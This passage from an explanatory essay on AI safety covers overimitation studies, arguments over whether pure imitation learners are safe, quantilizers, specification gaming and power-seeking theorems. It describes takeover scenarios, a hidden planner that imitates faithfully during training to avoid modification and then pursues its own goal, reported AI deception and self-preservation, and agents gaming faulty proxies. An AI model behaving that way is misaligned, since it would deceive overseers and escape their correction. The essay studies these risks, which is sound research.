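If people learn from reward how much to copy, we need to explain why they repeatedly copy too little. The students in the arrowhead experiment had three seasons to learn that copying helped, but Acerbi and colleagues saw no increase in copying from one season to the next. Perhaps the advantage was too small or too gradual to notice. In the experiments with coloured squares, by contrast, the main thing to learn was how reliable the majority was.

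People can also leave exploration (trying options of uncertain value) to others. If everyone can see the results, each person has a reason to wait for others to explore, and the group explores too little. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) finds mixed evidence that people free-ride in this way. In some experiments, participants explored less in groups than alone, although the groups' results improved. In another, participants who watched highly exploratory partners explored more themselves.

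Morishita and Suzuki describe a preregistered experiment in which participants preferred partners who explored less, although a free-rider ought to watch people who try many things. The preference was strongest among those who mainly copied actions. Participants who paid more attention to their partners' rewards were more likely to choose an exploratory partner. Choosing a partner who explores little makes sense for someone who wants a dependable action to copy, but that partner will seldom reveal anything new.

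### Overimitation

People also sometimes overimitate, which means they copy steps that plainly contribute nothing to the result. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, with some useless steps included. When the box was transparent and the steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to leave them out, while the children kept performing them. In 2007 Derek Lyons and colleagues found that children continued to copy useless steps even after training in how to spot them. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* adds that orangutans do not overimitate either, and that human adults overimitate more than preschool children do.

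Adults might be trying to please the experimenter when they copy, so *Social Learning in the Real-World* studied people who did not know they were in an experiment. Of 100 people who saw a demonstration, 84 performed some or all of its useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 who saw no demonstration. The rates for younger children, older children and adults did not differ significantly.

There are several competing explanations for why children copy useless steps. According to the causal account, which *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* describes, children mistake these steps for necessary ones and copy them automatically. On a social account, they copy to be like the demonstrator or get along with them. A third idea, which *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* discusses, is that copying everything is a quick way to learn conventions and rituals, whose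 steps have no visible function.

Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects to make causal mistakes unlikely. The 94 children, aged five to eight, still overimitated substantially, and the older ones overimitated more, although they should have been harder to confuse. The older children also copied a live demonstrator more than one on video, as a social account would predict. But they copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact, which is harder to explain as a wish to get along.

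Causal reasoning seems to play some part in what children copy. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites an experiment in which children copied a useless step less often when the demonstrator used a different tool for it. As its title indicates, children also overimitate more after failing at a task. No single explanation fits all these results, and different children may copy for different reasons.

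The tasks that show overimitation and those that show under-copying give people very different feedback, which may explain why the findings appear to conflict. A participant who designs an arrowhead sees a score after every hunt and can tell whether a change has helped. A child who copies every step gets the reward from the box, and nothing about the outcome shows that some steps were useless. Those steps also take only a few seconds, so if people learn from reward when to stop copying, the child gets very little to learn from.

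### People as planners

On this evidence, people generally start by copying what someone else has done, and change course when their own results suggest something better. But they give too much weight to their own results, and they keep copying admired people and useless steps even when this doesn't improve their payoff. An anchor learned from human behaviour would therefore include people's experimentation as well as their habits, and some of those habits would serve no purpose.

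The designer of an agent with such an anchor also decides in advance how far it may depart from the anchor, whereas a contestant with an idea for an entirely different program could submit it. Such entries were rare but produced some of the largest improvements, and a strict limit would have made both rarer. But contestants could safely pursue a higher score by any route, because the score was the goal of the contest. If an agent's proxy reward is imperfect, its highest-scoring departures from human behaviour may be the harmful ones.

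## Whether an agent that only imitates is safe

Under the strictest anchor, an agent's KL divergence from human behaviour is zero, so in any situation it takes each action exactly as often as a person would. It has no proxy reward to overoptimize. Any remaining danger comes from the people it copies, the system that copies them, or how that system is used.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an agent that only imitates humans would very probably not cause human extinction, however advanced it became. They reason that no human has ever gained enough control over humanity to leave everyone else defenceless, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An agent that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitation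 learner would imitate people well, so it would probably not do this.

The conclusion covers extinction after a takeover, but not fraud, manipulation or the other harms that people already do to one another. It also applies only to systems trained solely to match human behaviour. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learners that plan over the long term much more dangerous, because designers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. They want regulators to restrict those systems without burdening imitators.

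They also think their argument shifts the burden of proof. Training pushes an imitator towards a harmless target, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe should be able to justify every step of the story. They examine six such stories, most of which involve some part of the imitator's program taking control of the rest.

### The attention director

*Dreams of Friendliness*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives one account of how a program that predicts people could come to seek power. Predicting what a person will do can be hard, and a good predictor may have to choose what to attend to and which lines of thought to follow. Some part of the program must make these choices, with accurate prediction as its goal. Control over humanity and its resources would help with almost any goal, if only by providing more computers, so that part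 of the program would try to gain it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the attention director needs only a modest model of what its choices do, in which a choice affects only the computation that produces the prediction and nothing that happens afterwards matters. In a more ambitious model, the computation runs on a physical computer, and a choice could affect the outside world through some quirk of the hardware. Engineers take great care to prevent such quirks, so no choice will have had an outside effect while a prediction was under way. Both models therefore fit the attention director's whole history, but the ambitious one includes a mechanism that explains none of it. A learner that favours simple explanations will settle on the modest model, which gives it no reason to look for hardware quirks or to try to control anybody.

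A critic could answer that the ambitious model adds no complexity, because the imitator already needs a detailed model of the Earth to predict people, and the Earth contains the computer. Cohen and Hutter respond that a model of the Earth includes only what actually happens. A planner has to compare actions it will never take, so it would also need rules for how each hypothetical choice would change the state of that computer, and those rules make the model more complicated.

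This reply is most convincing for an imitator that learns from a fixed set of records. If developers also train it on what happened after people saw its outputs, the training data include the effects of its choices on the world, and the ambitious model begins to explain some of the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor whose training excludes that feedback loop.

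### Whether optimal behaviour is simpler than human behaviour

David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* starts from the fact that human decisions result from planning. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should therefore learn a similar planning process. Cohen and Hutter describe the danger that it will learn a better planner than the human one. "Achieve X" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would". If people's actions in some situation looked like the best way to achieve X, the imitator might adopt the simpler description. In a similar situation later, it would achieve X optimally, which might involve taking control of humanity to ensure success.

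Cohen and Hutter find it odd that a system could be clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell human planning from optimal planning. The imitator has to account for all of its data at once, so a rule such as "act like a human, except in situations A, B and C, where you act optimally" is more complicated than acting like a human throughout. Nobody could assemble a data set of only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognise them. And if optimal behaviour includes seizing the world's resources to make sure of reaching a goal, no human has ever behaved optimally, not even those who work to make computer chips ever smaller.

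Data can quickly outweigh a preference for simplicity. Suppose people choose the better of two actions 90% of the time. One model gives that action a 90% probability, and a simpler model gives it 99.9%. Each decision favours the first model by 0.37 nats on average. After a hundred decisions, the data are nearly 10¹⁶ times as probable under the first model, which is enough to justify about 53 extra bits of complexity. Real behaviour provides plenty of evidence like this. For example, a model that predicted optimal play would have fitted the arrowhead experiments badly, because the students copied too little.

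The data are less useful for telling the two descriptions apart in situations unlike any in the records, where learned imitators also make most of their errors.

### Demons, characters and hidden planners

Another story, from Paul Christiano in 2016, concerns a predictor that considers many possible explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting it. These beings hope that someone is running a predictor that will take them seriously. At a crucial moment they would broadcast something no human would do, and the predictor would repeat it. Cohen and Hutter point out that the beings would have to find our world by luck, sampling from some range of worlds worth influencing. An explanation that samples from the same range without the beings is simpler and fits the data just as well.

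In a 2022 short story, Gwern Branwen imagines an imitator of human text whose recent output starts to look like the opening of a tale about a superintelligent AI. The imitator continues the tale, which ends in human extinction. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is very unlikely unless somebody sets it up. Even then, they say, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and human authors can describe a takeover only in outline because they don't know how to carry one out. This is a good answer about extinction but a poor one about smaller harms, because many authors could write working instructions for breaking into a badly protected server.

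Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2023, remarking that anything able to simulate a human working out how to reach a goal must contain that ability itself. The worry is that using this ability would reveal the advantages of controlling people. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine of this kind takes in a goal, a list of available actions and their effects, and returns a plan. If the plan is to buy computers by sending emails, the computers are not bought until something sends the emails. They add that an imitator needs to plan only as well as humans do, which is fairly well but a bit lazily.

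In the last story, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, the imitator's network contains a planner with its own goal. During training, the planner lets the network imitate people accurately so that training won't change the planner. After training, it pursues its goal. Hubinger and colleagues argued only that this might happen, and their examples involved reinforcement learners.

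Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that a network trained to imitate people would end up containing a planner. First, the planner would need to represent itself as part of a program on Earth that will still exist after the next training step, and predicting people doesn't require this. Second, the planner would contribute nothing during training, because another part of the network would work out what a human would do and the planner would only approve the answer. Training adjusts every part of a network to improve its predictions, so it would gradually turn the planner into something more useful. Cohen and Hutter are less confident of the second reason because it depends on how future networks are built. The first reason is also open to doubt, because human writing now includes a great deal about how developers train AI systems, and a model that predicts such writing will learn about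 it.

### People with overwhelming power

The six replies defend the argument against hijacking, but its premises about people also need examining. Nobody has taken control of humanity, but nobody has ever been able to, and many people have sought as much power as they could get. We have no record of what a person does when taking over the world would be easy and safe. An imitator in that position would have no examples to copy, so we cannot tell from history whether a good imitation would decline to take over.

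The imitator may be no more able to take over than people are. In that case it is safe because it is weak, and it becomes less safe as its abilities improve. The other premise, that few people would accept extinction, is more robust, since their own families and friends would die too. But a person who would never exterminate humanity might still rule it badly for life. A participant in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the general concern that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

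An imitation of a person can also run faster than any person and be copied. At fifty times human speed, it does a year's work in about a week, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Suppose that one person in a million would do something catastrophic if given the means, and that a company runs a million imitators, each modelled on a different person chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is modelled on such a person is 63%. The company could instead run a million copies of an imitator modelled on one carefully chosen person, but if it chose wrongly, all of them would be dangerous.

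Other copies of the agent might stop a dangerous one, as people often stop each other. But Cohen and Hutter compare only one imitator with one human. A million copies could together do something no group of humans has ever done, even if each copy could pass for human.

### Inherited goals

Imitation also transmits motives. A faithful imitation of a negotiator will bluff, and one of an ambitious official will look for allies. Bengio and colleagues think that training on human writing plausibly teaches a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, in ways its developers don't intend or control. Cohen also co-wrote their paper, and the two positions are compatible because Bengio and colleagues locate the danger in human-like drives combined with superhuman capabilities.

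Bengio and colleagues point to growing evidence of deception and self-preservation in AI systems. That evidence doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because developers usually train these systems further after the imitation stage. Bengio and colleagues expect this further training to worsen such behavior when it rewards answers for their effect on the people rating them.

The maximum-entropy measure of goal-directedness, which gave the scores for the mouse and the cheese, shows why an imitator of goal-directed people is itself goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues begin with a utility function, a score for each outcome that the agent might be pursuing. For every level of success the agent could have, they construct the most random policy that achieves it. When the agent makes a single decision, each of these policies has the form

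π_β(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a. At β = 0 the policy picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The measure uses whichever β best predicts what the agent really does:

goal-directedness = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of 1 for cheese and −1 for none, the best β is 0.69. The average log-probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, which gives its score of 0.19.

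The goal-directedness score adds up over decisions, and each decision among n actions can contribute at most ln n. An agent that makes six choices among ten actions could therefore score up to 13.8 nats. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number does not change the score, and an agent always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect.

The score doesn't depend on how the agent came to behave as it does. A perfect imitator of the mouse scores the same as the mouse in the same situations, even if it never received any cheese, and the same is true for a perfect imitator of a person. When an agent imitates many individuals, its score also depends on what it knows about which one it is copying. Suppose that 80% of mice always run to the cheese and 20% always run away from it. Every mouse scores 0.69. An imitator with no information about which mouse it is copying runs to the cheese 80% of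 the time and scores only 0.19. If it has a record of one mouse's earlier runs, it can copy that mouse exactly and also score 0.69. A language model may likewise seem aimless when averaged over all writers, but become much more purposeful once the text so far points to a determined author.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff, while wind pushed them towards the edge. The score fell towards zero as the researchers made the agents' moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, because reaching a larger target is easier and so is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it.

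Applying the measure to a language model is harder. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for "pursuing" its own actions, so scoring a model on the text it writes reveals little. Researchers have to choose outcomes beyond the text and run the model in an environment where it can affect them, and the calculation may be too large to carry out. The result also holds only for the situations they test, so an imitator could match people's goal-directedness there and differ from them elsewhere.

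*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent's behaviour and used probes to try to read information about the goal from the model's internal activity. The agent coped with changes that didn't make a task harder, and with having to reach an intermediate goal first. But its behaviour was affected by harder tasks and by irrelevant features that looked like goals. Failure on a hard task is ambiguous, because the agent may have been pursuing the goal but lacked the ability to reach it.

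### Predicting people may take more than human ability

If an imitator is safe partly because its abilities are merely human, its safety depends partly on whether imitation training stops at human ability. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that it does not stop there. For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply 89 by 97 and write down 8,633 first. A model that predicts the line from left to right has to factor 8,633, and factoring is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large.

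Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, but a model would need to know how the world works to predict it. Writers may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict word by word. Predicting which mistake a writer will make also takes a different ability from making it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

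Some commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accept its conclusion but not all of its reasoning. They agree that perfect prediction is harder than being human, but argue that perfect chess is too, and that the difficulty of a perfect score does not show how close any real system will come to it. Even if they are right, training continues to reward better prediction after a model reaches human level.

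Greater ability does not always make the behaviour less human, since the actress still delivers her character's lines, but it would in the case of the list of primes. Given a large product that nobody had factored, a strong enough predictor would continue with the correct primes, because such lines always continue that way. No human could have written the finished line, even though it would look just like the ones in the records.

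### Imitating someone who is learning

An imitator may fall well short of the people it copies in its ability to keep learning. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, imagines training an imitator on the moves of a game-playing program that starts knowing nothing and improves over a million rounds of practice. The developers then freeze the imitator's internal settings (its weights) and let it continue playing. Byrnes expects that it could play as well as the program it watched but would not keep improving as that program would.

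The program learns by changing its weights millions of times, with each change building on earlier ones, while the frozen imitator can only process the record of the game so far, in the limited number of steps its network allows before each move. An ideal imitator that considered every possible computer program would find the original learning method and run it, but no real computer could do that. Byrnes believes the same limit applies to copying people. A language model can imitate someone today, or the same person after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but not the years that person might spend building a field that does not yet exist.

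One commenter on Byrnes's post replies that a model can learn by writing notes to itself. Byrnes answers that the notes are like a textbook in an unfamiliar subject. A person gets better at understanding the textbook while studying it, but a frozen model starts every step no better prepared than before. Byrnes predicts that a model trained without any trace of linear algebra could not extend the subject from textbooks alone, though nobody has tried this. On a much smaller scale, another commenter built a network that imitated a standard method for learning which of several slot machines pays best. The network was trained on records of only 50 steps but kept learning successfully up to step 100. So a frozen imitator can copy a simple way of learning, and the dispute is over whether it could copy one as rich as a person's. AI agents that now work for long periods don't settle the question,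 because their training goes beyond imitation.

Learning on the job is useful, so developers have a strong reason to add it by other means. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem may be easier than it seems, and that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But if an imitator keeps learning by a method that does not aim at imitation, it may move away from human behaviour, and Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers it. The argument also does not cover an agent that optimizes a reward while staying close to an imitator, a combination that Cohen and colleagues warn against relying on.

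## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better human-like actions

A quantilizer is one of the simplest agents that optimize a goal while staying close to human behaviour. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The agent ranks the actions a person might take by their expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10%. MIRI gives the example of an agent that has no reason to avoid causing a stock market crash because its only goal is to win money on the market. Human traders seldom cause crashes, so an agent that draws its actions from their behaviour should seldom cause them either.

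### The rule and its guarantee

Let γ(a) be the probability that the anchor gives to action a. The quantilizer goes down the list of actions from highest to lowest expected utility until their anchor probabilities add up to q. It then takes each of those actions with probability

Q(a) = γ(a) / q,

and never takes the rest. If the last action on the list would push the total past q, it gets only the probability that remains. For outputs A, B and C, a 0.5-quantilizer gives the same result as a twofold ratio bound, with C at 4% and A at 96%. At q = 1 the agent simply imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that chooses the best action a person might conceivably take.

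To build a quantilizer, designers can train a model to imitate people, draw a large sample of actions from it and estimate the utility of each. They use these estimates to find the minimum score for the top fraction q of actions. The agent then draws new actions until one reaches that score, which takes 1/q draws on average. A one-in-a-million quantilizer would need about a million draws for every choice. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether the advantage over the underlying imitator is worth so much computing.

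A common substitute is best-of-N sampling, in which the agent draws N actions and takes the best. The agent can choose only an action it has drawn, so no action becomes more than N times as likely as under the anchor. With the same cap, best-of-N gains less utility than a quantilizer. If utility follows a standard normal distribution under the anchor, the best of ten draws averages 1.54, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.75. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, also warn that naively increasing N can make a language model's responses worse, as extra draws did in the example with output C.

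The case for quantilizing rests on a short proof. Suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the utility function leaves out. Since Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q, the agent's expected hidden cost satisfies

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

The last sum is the anchor's own expected hidden cost. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the people it imitates, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. These bounds hold even if the designers do not know what the costs are or which actions cause them.

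No other rule gets more expected utility while keeping the expected cost to at most 1/q times the anchor's for every possible cost function. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the anchor does, and the whole hidden cost falls on that action, the expected cost exceeds this limit. Each action's probability must therefore be capped at 1/q times its probability under the anchor. Within these caps, the way to get the most utility is to raise the best action to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. A designer who knows something about where the hidden costs lie may be able to do better.

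### Choosing q

The bound also helps a designer choose q. Suppose utility is standard normal under the anchor, so the average human action scores 0 and about one in six scores above 1. Suppose also that the anchor's expected hidden cost is 0.01, as it would be if one human action in 10,000 were a mistake with a hidden cost of 100. For each q, subtracting the largest expected hidden cost the bound allows from the quantilizer's average utility gives a guaranteed value.

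| q | Average utility | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Each tenfold reduction in q multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less utility than the one before. As q shrinks, the guaranteed value therefore rises to a peak near q = 0.025 and then falls sharply. At the peak, the worst action the agent would still accept has a utility of 1.94, equal to the guaranteed value, because accepting a few more actions raises the guaranteed value as long as their utility exceeds it.

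The right q depends heavily on the anchor's hidden cost, which designers can only estimate. If that cost is 0.1, the best q is about 0.18, which guarantees a value of 0.90. A designer who mistakenly believes the cost is 0.01 and chooses a q of 0.025 could end up with a value of −1.66.

These are worst cases, in which every costly action is among the highest-scoring ones. If hidden costs were unrelated to utility, the agent's expected cost would stay at 0.01 for any q. Bob's travel plans suggest that the two are often related, since the fastest plans were fast because they ignored safety, law and comfort. If every high-scoring action is harmful, no value of q gives a good result, and the designers need a better utility function.

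### When imitating or maximizing is better

The proof assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only make an action worse, but the utility function can also leave out good effects of people's actions. For example, a surgeon who double-checks the equipment performs fewer operations a day, so an agent that selects for speed would tend to discard the checking along with the wasted time.

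*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses the case where hidden effects can be good or bad. True performance is the explicit reward U plus an implicit reward that the agent never sees. Carey assumes that the demonstrations' average implicit reward is at least −k. The strategy with the best guaranteed performance then depends on how large the hidden gains and losses can be.

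| Possible hidden effects | Best strategy | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of at most c, unlimited losses | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Losses of at most c, unlimited gains | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest U − c, or anchor's average U − k |
| Unlimited gains and losses | Imitating | Anchor's average U − k |

When c is 0, the first row is Taylor's result. Even moderate hidden gains weaken it considerably. If the standard normal example allowed hidden gains of up to 1, the best q would rise from about 0.025 to 0.82, and the guaranteed value would fall from 1.94 to 0.09. The anchor's average cost could then be small because large gains on some actions offset large losses on others, and the quantilizer might keep the losses and discard the gains. MIRI mentions a similar weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly when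 ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

The last row probably best describes an agent with wide freedom to act in the world, which could do enormous good or harm in ways nobody anticipated. Quantilizing suits more limited tasks, where a modest improvement on human performance is enough and people's unnoticed good effects are small. It also needs some actions that people take fairly often and that score well above average, because otherwise the agent adds risk for little gain.

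Carey also warns about agents that always pick the action with the highest weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. When there are very many possible actions, even a typical human action has a tiny probability. Picking it every time multiplies that probability enormously, so hidden losses have no limit.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a faulty proxy:

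- **Mountain Car.** A car between two hills should reach the finish as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right.
- **Hopper.** A simulated one-legged robot should stay up and travel forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward.
- **Video Pinball.** The agent should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the proxy is the ordinary score, which trapping the ball increases.

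People had supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations of the three games. Carey ranked these by proxy reward and trained networks to imitate the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. For comparison, one network imitated all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learner maximized the proxy.

All three maximizers got high proxy rewards but performed badly. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every game. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

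Pinball was the only game in which quantilizers had a theoretical guarantee, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score. But the guarantee covers exact quantilizers, and Carey's networks only approximated one from a limited number of demonstrations. Their proxy scores in pinball showed no clear improvement as q fell, so they probably failed to reproduce the play they were copying. The top 1% of demonstrations contained only about four games in pinball, compared with 38 in Hopper. Hopper demonstrators who leaned forward also tended to travel further, so selecting for the proxy also selected for good performance.

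Choosing at random among high-scoring options can help even without human demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random from those where the observed reward reached some threshold and stays there. A maximizer would go straight to a state where a fault produced the highest reading. If only one in a hundred high-reward states is faulty, this agent has a 1% chance of ending up in a faulty one. That result depends on real high-reward states outnumbering the faulty ones. Sampling from human-like actions relies on a different assumption, that people seldom choose the harmful option.

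### Many choices in a row

Taylor's proof covers a single choice, and the protection can disappear over a long series of choices. Over six choices with q = 0.1, an agent can make a particular sequence of actions a million times more likely than it was under the anchor. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Suppose an agent decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and its human anchor does each half the time. Unknown to its designers, another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. A 0.5-quantilizer can double the probability of either decision, from one half to one. It could therefore produce any million-bit program, including a dangerous AI, although a person trading at random would practically never produce that program.

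One solution is to quantilize over whole plans. The agent draws complete plans from the anchor, ranks them and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No plan then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the anchor, however many steps it has. But this severely limits how much the agent can gain on a long task. Suppose a task consists of 100 independent choices, each with standard normal utility, and the utilities add up. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes each choice separately gets an average total of about 175, but it can make a sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. One that picks a whole plan can make it at most ten times as likely, but gets an average total of only about 17.5, which is less than a fifth of a standard deviation per choice.

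Another solution is to assume that hidden costs also add up, so that the cost of each choice doesn't depend on the others. The expected cost of each choice is then at most 1/q times the anchor's, and so is the total. This assumption is reasonable when the choices have little to do with one another, as when an agent recommends films to different people. It fails in the trading example, where the trades are harmful only in combination.

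Vanessa Kosoy extended this approach to sequential problems, in which each action affects the situation the agent faces next. Her method, quantilal control, limits how much time the agent spends in each state instead of how often it takes each action. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

average reward − η · max over s of [ Z_agent(s) / Z_anchor(s) ],

where Z(s) is the share of time spent in state s, usually with later time counting for less, and η is the anchor's expected hidden penalty. For a single choice this reduces to ordinary quantilization, and the quantity being maximized is the guaranteed value from the table of q. If human drivers spend one hour in 10,000 on a road that sometimes floods, an agent with a maximum ratio of 5 spends at most one hour in 2,000 there. A limit on each turn of the wheel would not ensure this, since many slightly unusual turns could take the car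 down that road every day.

Kosoy proved that the best policy needs to consider only the current state when the discount factor is constant. A computer can find such a policy in polynomial time, as it can for ordinary optimal control. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random.

The method requires a finite list of states and a correct account of how actions lead from one state to another. It also assumes that harm depends on the states the agent visits and adds up over time. If the state included the complete record of past trades, the dangerous program would be a state of its own, and the limit would cover it. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible records of a million trades, far too many for any computer to list.

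### How much selection the anchor allows

An anchor can also be too narrow. A very accurate model of a person might predict almost exactly what that person will do, leaving the agent little to choose from. If the anchor gives one action a probability of 99.9%, a 0.01-quantilizer still takes that action at least 90% of the time. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but some of that variety would come from the model's errors and might include actions no person would take.

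Designers could widen the anchor by predicting what the person would do in slightly different circumstances. They might change the order in which the person sees the options, or suppose the person had just thought of a random word. People often miss a good action only because it did not occur to them, and small changes like these would add some of those actions to the anchor. But changing a circumstance that matters to the decision can make the anchor worse, as when a designer varies the room temperature for an agent deciding whether to wear a coat. Designers could also imitate many people, which would add variety but also include the habits of the most reckless.

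A more theoretical objection is that a small q allows a great deal of selection. Picking from the top fraction q amounts to log₂(1/q) bits of selection, or about 20 bits when q is one in a million. A quantilizer does as well as a perfect maximizer whose plan must fit into log₂(1/q) bits, up to a constant number of bits. A short plan can still be very harmful if it uses powerful tools, for example by telling someone to run a particular program. On this view, quantilizing is no safer than restricting how much a maximizer can output, and few researchers consider that restriction a sufficient safeguard.

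However, the comparison assumes an anchor that gives every short plan a reasonable probability, as when an agent picks programs at random. A plan can be short and still be one that almost nobody would carry out. If a person would carry out a harmful plan once in a billion times, a one-in-a-million quantilizer does so at most once in a thousand. The objection is correct that this margin disappears quickly. If people would carry out the plan once in a million times, the same quantilizer might do it every time. So the safety of a given q depends on how rare the worst human actions are, which is hard to measure when they hardly ever happen.

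*Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying imitator to the extent that it is more powerful. The guarantee is consistent with this, since reducing q increases both the average utility and the possible hidden harm. But the two grow at different rates, and in the standard normal example the first few steps away from imitation gain much more than they risk. The bits of selection also measure the quantilizer's KL divergence from its anchor, ln(1/q) nats, or 2.3 at q = 0.1, although a KL budget of that size would not cap every action as quantilization does.

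### Building maximizers and seeking power

An agent that is content with a good result may still decide that building a maximizer is the best way to get one. MIRI replies that this may not be an effective way to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the anchor distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it, however well that action scores.

How likely a quantilizer is to hand its work to a maximizer depends on the task. A person organizing a conference will hardly ever build a powerful AI to help, but a person working on AI might. Suppose that a human in the agent's position would hand the work to a maximizer one time in 10,000, and that doing so scores better than anything else. A 0.01-quantilizer could then do it one time in 100, and a 0.0001-quantilizer would do it every time. As people delegate more work to AI systems, anchors learned from recent behaviour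 will make such actions more likely.

A further objection is that agents tend to seek power even if they are not maximizers. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove this for several kinds of agent by counting goals. In their example, Pac-Man can be eaten by a ghost or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a maximizer survives in four of them. Survival is useful for more goals because it leaves more outcomes open, which Turner and Tadepalli regard as a form of power.

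The same count works for a 0.5-quantilizer if its anchor gives each outcome a probability of one third. The quantilizer then picks the best outcome two thirds of the time and the second best one third of the time. It survives one third of the time in the two assignments where being eaten is best, and at least two thirds of the time in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that take the best of several random options or accept anything above a threshold. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, each of these kinds of agent favours the larger set in at least n times as many arrangements of the utilities as it favours the smaller.

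For quantilizers, the proof requires an anchor that treats all outcomes as equally likely, but people bring about some outcomes far more often than others. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,001 possible outcomes involve seizing power, but people bring about one of those only once in a thousand times. With that anchor, a 0.1-quantilizer seizes power at most 1% of the time, whatever its goal. Counting outcomes is therefore of little use in predicting whether a quantilizer with a human anchor will seek power. That depends on how often people seek power in the same position, and most people do seek it in modest ways, such as saving money or asking for a promotion.

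The theorems also count goals without predicting which ones developers will choose. Turner and Tadepalli point out that their results do not apply to an agent whose behaviour cannot be redirected by changing its goal. A pure imitator is one example, because it has no utility function to change. They speculate that more capable training methods will produce agents that are easier to redirect. A smaller q also makes a quantilizer easier to redirect, which removes some of the protection that imitation provides.

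### Setting the limit from data

Quantilization leaves designers to guess the anchor's hidden cost. When they can observe the harm, they can use records of it to set the limit. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy whose rate of harm is acceptable and a new policy that developers have optimized but not yet tried. They combine the two as

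π_β(a) ∝ min( π_new(a), β · π_safe(a) ),

which cuts each action's probability to at most β times what the safe policy gives it, then scales the results up so that they add to 1. A small β gives back the safe policy and a large one gives the new policy.

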